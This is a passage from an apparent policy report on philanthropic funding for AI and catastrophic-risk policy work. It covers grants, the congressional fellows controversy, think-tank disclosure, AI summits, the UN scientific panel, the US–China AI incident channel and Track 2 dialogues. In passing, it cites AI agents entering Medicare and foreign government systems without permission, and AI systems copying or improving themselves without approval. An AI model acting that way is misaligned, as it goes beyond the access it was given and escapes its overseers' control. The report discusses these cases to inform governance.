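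Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, its 2025 round would distribute about $34.9 million, compared with $19.9 million in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decided how far to trust each of them. Much of the money went to technical research rather than to advising governments.

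Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a smaller fund. The fund gave $1.68 million to ten projects in 2025, according to the charity's *2025 Impact Report*, and its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three more grants from October 2026. Finland's foreign ministry, which paid for the 2017 Oxford report, is unusual among these funders because it was also the client.

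The table shows some of the grants most closely related to briefing and training. The Simon Institute's early figures come from the EA Forum's entry on the institute, and the figure for its 2024 grant comes from Longterm Wiki's record of the grant. The figure for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in US government offices, comes from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

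| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Finland's foreign ministry | Global Priorities Project | Not stated |
| By July 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Simon Institute | $820,000 |
| By July 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Simon Institute | Over $380,000 |
| 2023 | Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna) | Horizon Institute | $11.8 million |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Simon Institute | $1,461,194 over two years |
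| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $565,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Simon Institute | $400,000 |
| 2025 | Founders Pledge | Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 |
| October 2026 | Founders Pledge | Dialogues on AI and nuclear risk with UNIDIR | $100,000 |

### Does a government's interest attract donors?

When a ministry commissions a study, it shows that someone in government wants the work. The commission also tests whether the team can produce something officials can use, gives the team some of the ministry's credibility, and may lead to public money for the next project. An institute could therefore hope that having a government client will attract donors.

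A donor learns more from a commission if the ministry paid more for it. Economists call an action a costly signal if its cost would deter most people who didn't mean it. Suppose a funder thinks half of its applicants produce work that ministries use. If 40 per cent of those applicants and 10 per cent of the rest can win a paid commission, having one raises the chance that an applicant is useful from 50 to 80 per cent. A friendly letter from an official is much easier to get. If 90 per cent of the useful applicants and 75 per cent of the rest can get one, it raises the chance only to about 55 per cent.

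Even a paid commission shows only that a client wanted a report, not that the report reduced a risk. Public accounts of the Finnish commission, for example, record no decision that the ministry changed as a result. The commission is better evidence about the team, because a funder can read the finished report and ask the ministry whether the work arrived on time and whether it would hire the team again. But a funder that already knows the ministry's officials may learn little from the commission that it couldn't learn by phoning them.

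A ministry's willingness to pay can also work against the applicant, because a donor may conclude that its own money isn't needed. The applicant should therefore specify what the ministry won't pay for, such as places for diplomats from poorer countries or an independent evaluation.

There are few documented cases of a grant following official interest. The closest is in Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*. In 2024 the charity's staff learned that current and former policymakers were frustrated by the lack of coordination among unofficial dialogues with Russia and China. Founders Pledge then designed a twice-yearly forum with the US National Academy of Sciences and arranged a $429,000 grant for it. Official interest came before the grant, but this is the funder's own account, and the policymakers had described a problem without commissioning anyone to solve it. The case suggests that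 an institute should tell funders what officials complain about, even if no official has commissioned its work.

A well-funded advocacy group with good government contacts may have received the money before it made the contacts. Six Founders Pledge members and the charity's fund gave $550,000 to help launch Global Shield, which later, in September 2024, hosted members of Congress and representatives of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to discuss how to carry out the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

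Dates can also mislead readers about why a grant was made. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant of $1.5 million to the Simon Institute came two months after the institute's course for diplomats in New York, but the course may not have led to the grant. The grant's description refers only to the institute's general work on international cooperation, and a foundation may well need more than two months to decide on that much money.

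The link to public money is easier to document. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists allied governments among the think tank's funders, alongside Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individuals. It doesn't specify whether an earlier commission led to the government money. A small institute can reasonably treat a commission as helpful in a funding application, but it would be unwise to accept one at a loss in the hope of attracting donors.

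### How Founders Pledge judges a proposal

Founders Pledge publishes six factors that it considers when it evaluates a grant. It gives no weights for them. For a $200,000 course on AI and other catastrophic risks for diplomats, they lead to questions like these:

| Factor | What the funder might ask | What the applicant could show |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | Would these diplomats learn this anyway? | A list of existing courses and what they leave out |
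| Trusted partners | Who will get the right people to attend? | A signed agreement with a mission or a UN institute |
| Avoiding harm and information hazards | Could the material help an attacker? | A specialist's review of the slides on pathogens |
| Funding gaps | Why hasn't somebody else paid? | Replies from other funders, and the ministry's limit |
| Organisational strength | Can this team run it? | Results from an earlier course, including the bad ones |
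| Timing and policy windows | Why this year? | The date of a negotiation that participants will attend |

Its recent grants fit the list fairly well. The October 2026 grant of $100,000 continues the Asilomar Dialogues on AI and nuclear risk, with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and UNIDIR. It pays for annual dialogues, working groups in Geneva and tabletop exercises, whose recommendations are meant to feed into UN processes. Diplomats already know UNIDIR, and many countries have permanent missions in Geneva, where the working groups meet.

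The Arms Control Negotiation Academy received its $100,000 in 2025 to add advanced AI to an existing curriculum, which is similar to the Oxford advice to add a day on existential risk to courses that security schools already teach. The grant also covers a research group, policy briefings and a conference in Reykjavik. Each of these grants would cover half the cost of the imaginary course, so its organisers might need a second funder or a cheaper plan.

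Founders Pledge sometimes helps to design projects instead of waiting for applications. It worked with Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear weapons, to develop a $400,000 project, based on research by one of its fund managers, on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun. An early conversation with a funder may therefore be more useful than a polished proposal. The drawback is that a funder who helps to design a project also helps to choose its research questions.

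Open calls are fairer to newcomers but very competitive. In April 2025 several foundations announced $10.2 million over two years for work on nuclear risk (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). The first call drew nearly 500 applications, of which 12 received a total of $5.44 million, so about one in 40 succeeded. That is about $11,000 per applicant, so an average applicant that spent more than this on staff time for its proposal would have lost money in expectation.

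A funder that rejects a proposal may still have money to give. Founders Pledge's fund took in $8.25 million in 2025, almost five times what it gave out, and had about $7.5 million left in early December. Founders Pledge said it would give out most of this over the following quarters. A rejected applicant may have failed to convince the funder, or the funder may have had too few staff to assess the proposal.

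### The break-even rule

A funder can compare the cost of a project with what it might achieve. It should consider funding the project if

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the increase in the probability that a decision changes, *V* is the value of that change and *C* is the cost. The break-even probability is therefore *C*/*V*. If a course costs $200,000 and the change would be worth $50 million, break-even is 0.4 per cent, or one success in every 250 such courses.

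A course that raised a state's chance of adopting a rule on AI incidents from 30 to 31 per cent would be worth $500,000 in expectation, two and a half times its cost.

The rule is useful because it shows how little a cheap project needs to achieve. But nobody can measure a probability as small as 0.4 per cent for a course, so the funder has to estimate it from other guesses. It might assume a 30 per cent chance that a participant will take part in a relevant negotiation, a 10 per cent chance that the course then changes her proposal, and a 5 per cent chance that her proposal changes the result. The product is 0.15 per cent, so the funder should say no. Doubling each guess, to 60, 20 and 10 per cent, would not be absurd either, and it would raise the product to 1.2 per cent, making the course look well worth funding.

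Averaging the guesses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the funder can't decide whether *p* is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The average reaches 0.4 per cent if the funder gives the higher figure only a one in three chance. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether that chance should be one in three or one in four.

A funder would need a very long time to learn the true figure from experience. If it is 1 per cent, an institute that ran 20 courses would still have an 82 per cent chance of changing nothing. If it is 0.1 per cent, that chance is 98 per cent, so 20 failures would hardly help the funder tell the two figures apart.

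The value of the change is a guess too. A rule might be worth $50 million because it cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. If it cuts the chance by only 0.01 points, it is worth $10 million, and break-even rises to 2 per cent.

Funders also choose among many proposals, and the highest-scoring ones will tend to be those that their authors or assessors overestimated, even if everyone is honest. A sensible funder would therefore demand a wide margin over break-even, and a further margin because the money has other uses. If its next-best project returns $3 for each dollar, the course has to reach 1.2 per cent.

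Some donors accept all this openly. Founders Pledge makes what it calls "hits-based bets", meaning grants that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal. Erik Byrenius, an investor and donor quoted in Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, compares his giving to venture investing, in which a few successes pay for the rest. The comparison is imperfect because a donor who pays for briefings may never know which one mattered, whereas a venture investor eventually finds out which companies made money.

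The best response is often to pay in stages. A funder could spend $20,000 on a pilot and release the other $180,000 only if participants draft better clauses afterwards. The pilot can show that one of the factors in *p* is close to zero, though it won't reveal *p* itself. Founders Pledge did something similar in 2025, when it gave the Institute for Security and Technology $140,000 to plan possible US–China dialogues before anyone paid for the dialogues.

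Applicants can help by giving a range for *p*, listing the steps behind it and naming the step they are least sure of. Funders should be more suspicious of an applicant who gives a single confident figure.

### When FTX collapsed

The Future Fund was part of the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it launched in February 2022, planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion that year, and shut down in November when FTX collapsed. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to Reuters figures cited in PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*.

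The fund's team resigned and warned grantees that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", as quoted in The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. People lost money they had been promised, and Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to leave his programme.

People who had already received money might have to return it. US bankruptcy law lets those who wind up a bankrupt company try to recover some of the gifts it made in the previous two years, and the Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so all its grants fell within that period. Grantees also had to decide whether it was right to keep money that might belong to FTX's customers. In February 2023 the University of Toronto was preparing to return nearly US$500,000 (Reevely, 2023, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly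 US$500K*). That November, the news organisation ProPublica agreed to return a grant that the Bankman-Fried family's foundation had given it for reporting on pandemic preparedness.

The Simon Institute depended heavily on the Future Fund. In April 2022, *Update on the Simon Institute* set out plans for two years and asked for funding. By July the Future Fund had provided $820,000 of the roughly $1.2 million that the institute had received from its two listed funders. The damage depended largely on how much of that $820,000 was still unspent in November, because the institute might have had to return it or might have left it untouched for fear of having to. However much was left, the institute had lost its largest listed source of future grants.

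The institute survived, and in 2023 it narrowed its work from catastrophic risks in general to AI. Its profile on the EA Forum attributes this to the technology's importance. That is a good reason, and the AI boom alone would have been enough to prompt the change. But Open Philanthropy's grant the next year came from its AI programme, and an outsider can't easily tell whether an institute changed its subject because of the evidence or the funding. An institute can make this easier to judge by publishing its reasons before it applies for a grant for the new work.

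### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro 2023) described the findings for Fortune. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

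Some critics said that the fellows gave the AI industry a way into Congress. The Washington Examiner quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calling this "a conflict of interest". Others feared that donors who worry about long-term dangers would draw attention away from rules that address more immediate harms and would constrain companies sooner.

Tallinn led the first large investment round of the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. A shareholder in one developer could gain from rules that burden its rivals and lose from rules that slow all developers, so the direction of any bias depends on the proposal. The Washington Examiner's main example is a bill that Senator Jim Banks introduced to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. American AI developers buy those chips and could benefit, while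 the chipmaker Nvidia could lose sales. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, but his office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The fellow had an opportunity to influence the bill, but there is no evidence in this example that he or she did.

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their views and leaves their work entirely to the host office. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have publicly criticised the apocalyptic arguments about AI. Defenders can also argue that a congressional office without its own technical expert will depend more on experts from the big technology companies. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

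These replies answer the accusation that donors dictate what fellows write. They don't fully answer the worry that donors set the agenda, because a donor who pays only for experts on AI decides which subject gets extra staff. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Donors will take this as evidence that the government needed the fellows, while critics will take it as evidence that a donor's influence continues after the grant ends.

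Officials can also mistake one donor's network for several independent sources. Tallinn's 2025 round included recommended funding for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which introduces researchers to British officials, and for the Simon Institute, which trains diplomats. It also included about $1 million for a technology and security centre at RAND, $548,000 for METR, which tests AI models, and $783,000 for the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. A minister might hear the same concern from all five and conclude that it is right. This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere, as long as the donor prefers applicants who already share his concerns.

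The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made some effort to widen its choices by appointing separate evaluators to consider fairness and freedom, but the fairness evaluators recommended $1.8 million, about 5 per cent of the total.

### Safeguards

Disclosing funders is the easiest way for a think tank to protect its independence. Every month, the Niskanen Center (2026), a Washington think tank, updates its list of all funders whose active contributions total $10,000 or more. The list gives the amount, the start and end dates and the department that receives the money, so a reader can see, for example, that the Quadrivium Foundation is giving $1 million between January 2026 and March 2028. The center does let donors whose identity it knows stay anonymous on the list. Brookings refuses anonymity to companies and governments, the donors most likely to want something from a think tank. CSIS's *Our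 Donors* separates foundations, companies and governments, which makes a long list easier to read.

Joint funds need the same treatment. The Carnegie Corporation of New York names the foundations behind each grant from the nuclear consortium, but some entries include "Other Funder(s)". One of the consortium's backers is anonymous, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. An institute that receives such a grant may be unable to tell a ministry exactly who is paying for its advice.

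A list of donors on a website also does little for an official who never looks at it. The brief itself should say who paid for it, and a fellow funded by a donor should tell colleagues so at the start of any work that affects that donor's interests.

Having several funders makes it easier for an institute to refuse a donor's demands and to survive a donor's collapse. Suppose an institute spends $900,000 a year and keeps $450,000 in reserve. The reserve would last six months if the institute lost its only funder, but eighteen months if it lost one of three equal funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund encourages mixed funding through matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays only when other donors give too. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the fund's 2025 recommendations.

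An organisation with three donors may in effect have one source of funding if all three hold shares in AI companies. A fall in those shares could shrink every grant in the same year, and the donors may have similar interests in regulation. Funding from a government, a membership scheme or a foundation with an older endowment would spread the risk better.

The funder and the institute should agree on publication rights in the contract, before anyone knows the findings. The clause might read: "The funder may comment on a draft within 30 days. The institute decides on the final text and may publish it." If the funder is a ministry, the clause also needs an exception for classified material, and someone other than the ministry's press office should decide what falls under it. Payment should depend on delivery dates and never on the conclusions. The Finnish ministry commented on the Oxford researchers'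 results, which probably improved them. If a clause like this had been published, readers would have known who decided on the final text.

Refusing company money removes the most direct conflict of interest. Horizon takes neither corporate nor government funding, according to fundsforNGOs. The rule is easy to check, but it doesn't cover a foundation whose donor owns part of a company. An institute that advises on AI rules could ask its large donors to declare any holdings in AI developers and publish the answers. Some donors would refuse, and a small institute may not feel able to turn down their money. It could at least avoid using such grants for work on rules that would affect AI developers.

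Outside review helps when an organisation can't change its source of funding. The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund shows one way for a funder to separate people from decisions about their own organisations. Two of the evaluators on its main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which the round recommended $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of that came from the main track, and the rest from the freedom evaluators. The separation is useful, although people on different panels may know one another well.

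An institute can do something similar with its own advice by sending a draft to two specialists. At least one should receive no money from the institute's donors and have a record of disagreeing with them. If that reviewer still objects to the recommendation after it is revised, the brief should include the objection in the reviewer's own words.

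## Persuading other governments

A pathogen or an AI system can do damage far from the country where it was made, so a foreign ministry can take good advice and train its diplomats yet barely reduce a global risk. The ministry eventually has to persuade other governments to act too, which usually takes years. Research institutes can help at almost every stage, but they don't make the decisions.

### How one government's concern spreads

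A champion state is a government that adopts an issue and puts its own diplomatic effort into persuading others to support it. It normally begins by forming a core group of a few states that share drafts and divide up the work of persuading the rest. The table lists the usual steps, though states often skip some or take them in a different order.

| Step | What an institute can supply | Where it often stalls |
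|---|---|---|
| Champion state | A briefing, a first proposal, a list of likely allies | The minister leaves, or no official has time for the subject |
| Core group | Research on what each state wants, help with drafts | The members are all close allies, so others see a bloc |
| Side events at larger meetings | Speakers, a room, a two-page paper | Only people who already agree turn up |
| Declaration | Draft wording, a comparison with earlier texts | States agree only after removing anything specific |
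| Shared scientific assessment | Authors, reviewers, evidence | Governments quarrel over who sits on the panel |
| Standing forum | Agenda papers, training for small missions | Delegates read out speeches, or the mandate runs out |
| Commitments | Legal drafts, methods for detecting a breach | The strongest states stay out, or nobody can check compliance |

The ban on blinding laser weapons went through most of these steps. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together specialists in lasers, eye injuries, warfare and law, and it published their findings in 1993. An institute might do this work today. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol banning the weapons, and it came into force in July 1998.

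Which state champions a proposal affects which governments listen. A state with a leading AI company can get good technical advice, but others may suspect it of protecting the company. Other states are easier to trust but have less to bargain with. A core group with both kinds of state, from more than one region, partly avoids this problem. An institute can help beforehand by finding out how each government has voted on similar texts and which official in each capital handles the subject.

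### The Oxford argument for building attention

The third recommendation of the Global Priorities Project's 2017 report was to build international attention to existential risk. The Project reasoned that joint action requires decision-makers to agree, and that they rarely agree on a subject few of them have heard of. Because attention builds slowly, the work should start long before it is needed.

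The report gives two precedents for this delay. Experts recognised climate change as a serious risk in the 1950s, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did not exist until 1988, and the Paris Agreement followed 27 years later. A protocol on blinding lasers, a much narrower subject, took 12 years from first proposal to entry into force.

These dates are correct but can mislead slightly. States agreed on the laser protocol after nine years, and it took another three for enough of them to ratify it. Climate change had also reached governments before the IPCC was founded in 1988, since the first World Climate Conference met in 1979. The length of a delay also depends on the starting point. The IPCC came three or four decades after the warnings of the 1950s, but 92 years after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896. In 1965,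 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines, 58 years before the first summit on AI safety.

A bigger weakness is that both precedents are successes, as are the report's other examples, which include acid rain, the ozone layer and biological weapons. Nobody keeps a list of the warnings that diplomats ignored, so the examples show that attention can lead to action but not how often it does.

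The researchers admitted that their steps might bring no tangible result, and they thought the risk might fall a great deal without the UN. Building attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing the risk. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because the same is true of wearing a seat belt to survive a crash. The value of the effort depends on how much it changes the odds, which the researchers said was extremely hard to model.

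They also expected the process to stall several times before it succeeded, so a team in the middle of it can't easily tell a pause from a failure. Their example was a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations, which the Secretary-General's office considered in 2013 and which had stalled by the time they wrote. In September 2024 states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is a general statement rather than an office. This fits their observation that general principles are easier to agree on than specific actions and sometimes achieve less.

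Finally, the researchers warned that raising awareness is hard to undo. If a hundred delegations first hear of AI risk as a plan to stop poor countries from using the technology, a correction will reach only some of them. The researchers advised anyone planning a large effort to consult widely first and to avoid alienating the scientists and companies whose help they would need. This seems the most useful advice in the chapter, and it takes little effort to follow.

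### AI summits from Bletchley to Geneva

Britain was the first state to champion AI safety. In July 2023 it used its turn as president of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on AI. In November it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not binding, but the summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which has probably been more useful than the declaration.

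Each later host changed the summit's focus somewhat. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, Bletchley focused on existential risk, Seoul on innovation and security, Paris on economic and social effects, and New Delhi on development and inclusion. Changing hosts gives many governments a stake in the process, but it also makes the agenda depend on the next host. A past host's position can change too. In February 2025, 15 months after hosting the Bletchley summit and under a new government, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration.

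Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Digital Watch expects a practical approach that applies existing rules on trade, human rights, intellectual property and security before anyone writes new ones. An institute that wants catastrophic risk on the agenda should therefore look for proposals that existing bodies could carry out. For example, national cyber security agencies could run a procedure for telling another state that an AI agent has entered its systems. The institute should bring such a proposal to Swiss officials while they are still drafting the agenda. Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, holds a monthly lunch in Geneva where diplomats and experts discuss preparations for the summit.

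The G7 shows how easily an earlier initiative can disappear from an agenda. In May 2026, its members updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies describe how they manage risks. G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies over lunch at Évian in June, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders' final texts did not mention the process.

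### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the Security Council

UN member states committed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to creating both a scientific panel to assess AI and a standing forum, and the General Assembly established both by resolution in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa.

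The panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue's co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. The report came 32 months after the Bletchley summit, which is very fast by IPCC standards.

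The Dialogue's position is less secure than the panel's. The panel has three years, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a White House adviser to the Geneva meeting, who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. In a later expert discussion, some participants called the meeting a first real chance for poorer countries to shape global rules, while others found it abstract.

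In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council. The Global Priorities Project had found it debatable whether the Council's task of maintaining peace and security extends to risks for humanity as a whole, but Council members now evidently think it covers AI. Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so a briefing is still far from a commitment. Ten of the 15 members serve only two-year terms, and many of them lack AI specialists. An institute could help most by briefing those missions beforehand, so that they know which of a laboratory's claims to question.

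### What institutes contributed

Researchers' clearest contribution is to the scientific assessments, since they are on record as writing the International AI Safety Report and sitting on the UN panel. At the July discussion, which Brookings and another think tank organised, participants thought that different forums were converging on the same risks, partly because the two reports covered similar ones. The reports' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because Bengio leads both groups and they draw on much of the same research.

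Institutes also bring diplomats together. On 5 February 2026 the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, invited permanent representatives, the heads of permanent missions, to its New York office, with Kenya, South Korea and the UK as co-hosts. According to the foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), they discussed how to make the panel and the Dialogue credible. The three co-hosts made a sensible small core group because they came from different regions.

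It is harder to show that the meeting changed anything. Speakers said that the panel should clarify risks and trade-offs without prescribing policy, and in July its co-chairs declined to make recommendations. But the General Assembly had already asked in its resolution for a policy-relevant, non-prescriptive report, so the co-chairs' decision can't be attributed to the meeting. Participants also warned against plenaries made up of speeches. An evaluator could ask the co-chairs why they chose their format and see whether anyone mentions the February meeting unprompted.

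### The US–China channel on AI incidents

The United States and China, the two governments with the most advanced AI, have held talks separately from these efforts. They held one round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a new round, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the new round took place in September, within the regular trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

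On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China confirmed both the next day. The announcement set no starting date for the channel. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement also didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose.

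Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but this was not in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was more cautious:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
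| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Military AI | Humans always take part in military decisions, and AI may not act alone in major operations | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives China's version of the September agreement, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's version of the November one. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. A single approval for an operation could cover thousands of targets. Joe Biden and Xi set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans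 should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

For the incident channel to be useful, each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree on a threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent that enters websites in the other country without permission. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email reached Australia 83 days after the agent got in. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese ministry's system in the same way, Washington could not warn Beijing until the company had noticed and told the US government.

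The experts in the article would set different thresholds for sending a message. Triolo's threshold is unauthorised access, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare incident would probably meet the first threshold but not the second. A low threshold produces many messages about small events, while a high one leaves staff with no experience of using the line when a real emergency comes. A monthly test message would partly solve the second problem.

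Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations means that they happen often and are led by people with direct access to their presidents. But either side could suspend the AI talks during a dispute over tariffs or chips, and trade negotiators don't usually know how to investigate a runaway agent. Washington tightened its chip controls only days before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments set the second round for 27 November, again under the trade framework.

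No public account traces the channel to an institute. InfoCom attributes the push for it to Bessent's preparatory meetings. *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) published by the Institute for Security and Technology, came out at the end of the summit, but American officials had announced their plan before the summit began. Researchers have a better chance of influencing the details that are still undecided than the decision to have a channel.

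### Talks outside official channels

Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different states. In Track 1.5 dialogues, serving officials also take part. Both are most valuable when governments aren't talking to each other, as in the 28 months between the official AI talks of May 2024 and September 2026.

An unofficial participant can explore a concession without committing their government. If a serving diplomat asks, "Would you accept inspections if we dropped the deadline?", the other side may treat the question as an offer and demand more, but if a retired general asks it, his government can say he wasn't speaking for it. Participants also learn what the other side means by words such as "control" or "incident", and whom to phone later.

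The best historical example comes from the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In 1962, official talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled over how to detect underground explosions. That September, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that nobody could tamper with unnoticed. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy and accepted a few such stations on Soviet territory. But the governments couldn't agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

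Results can reach governments when participants brief their own ministries, publish a joint text that officials can copy, or later take government jobs. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and called for limits that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A diplomat can use a sentence like that in an official draft, knowing that respected people on both sides have accepted it.

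Meetings that include people in power are easier to connect to policy but harder for outsiders to judge. A week before the Shenzhen summit, American political and business figures met Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing. *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (News, 2026) reports that state media called the exchange "candid, in-depth and constructive", a generic description. The meeting was about US-China relations in general rather than AI. Brookings, by contrast, published a summary of its July discussion, without names, so that other governments could at least read the arguments.

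Unofficial talks also have limits. Chinese participants often work for institutions close to the state and may not speak freely, though someone in government will probably hear what they learned because of those ties. American participants may have no access to the current administration. The same few experts can meet year after year without telling anyone new. Funders can reduce this problem by asking which official will receive the results before they pay for a dialogue.

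A Track 2 group could write a first draft of the incident channel's reporting threshold in a weekend. The organisers write 20 short descriptions of imaginary incidents, from an agent that reads a public database too often to one that disrupts a power grid. Each delegation separately marks the incidents it would want to hear about within a day and the ones it would be willing to report. The incidents that both delegations would want to hear about and would report form the draft threshold. The next meeting can discuss the incidents that a delegation would want to hear about but would not report.

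### Could a warning start a race?

Warning a government that AI may become powerful enough to endanger humanity may also make it want that power and try to build such AI before others do. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly the work of the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter led to a small committee, and a British report of 1941 did more to start the full American programme. Both came from scientists who feared a German bomb, but Germany turned out not to be close to building one.

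A rough calculation shows when a warning has this effect. Suppose racing raises a state's chance of leading by *q* and leadership is worth *V*, while racing raises the chance of a catastrophe by *r* and the catastrophe would cost that state *D*. Racing looks attractive if

*q* × *V* > *r* × *D*

Suppose *q* is 20 percentage points, *V* is 100, *r* is 5 points and *D* is 300. The gain from racing (*qV*) is 20 and the loss (*rD*) is 15, so the state races. If a briefing convinces the minister that *r* is 10 points, the loss rises to 30 and she should hold back. But if the same briefing also convinces her that leadership is worth 200, the gain rises to 40 and she should race, because the net gain is now 10, up from 5 before the briefing.

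She may also think that a rival will race whatever she does. Her own restraint then prevents less, so *r* is smaller. If *r* is 2 points, the loss is only 6. A warning without any prospect of agreement can therefore be worse than no warning, and channels and ways to check compliance matter even to someone who mainly cares about the danger.

In 2026, though, one more briefing on AI's potential is unlikely to start a race, because one is already under way. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit, and companies advertise the power of their models every week. The objection still applies to less famous technologies, and to a briefing that describes AI as a decisive weapon.

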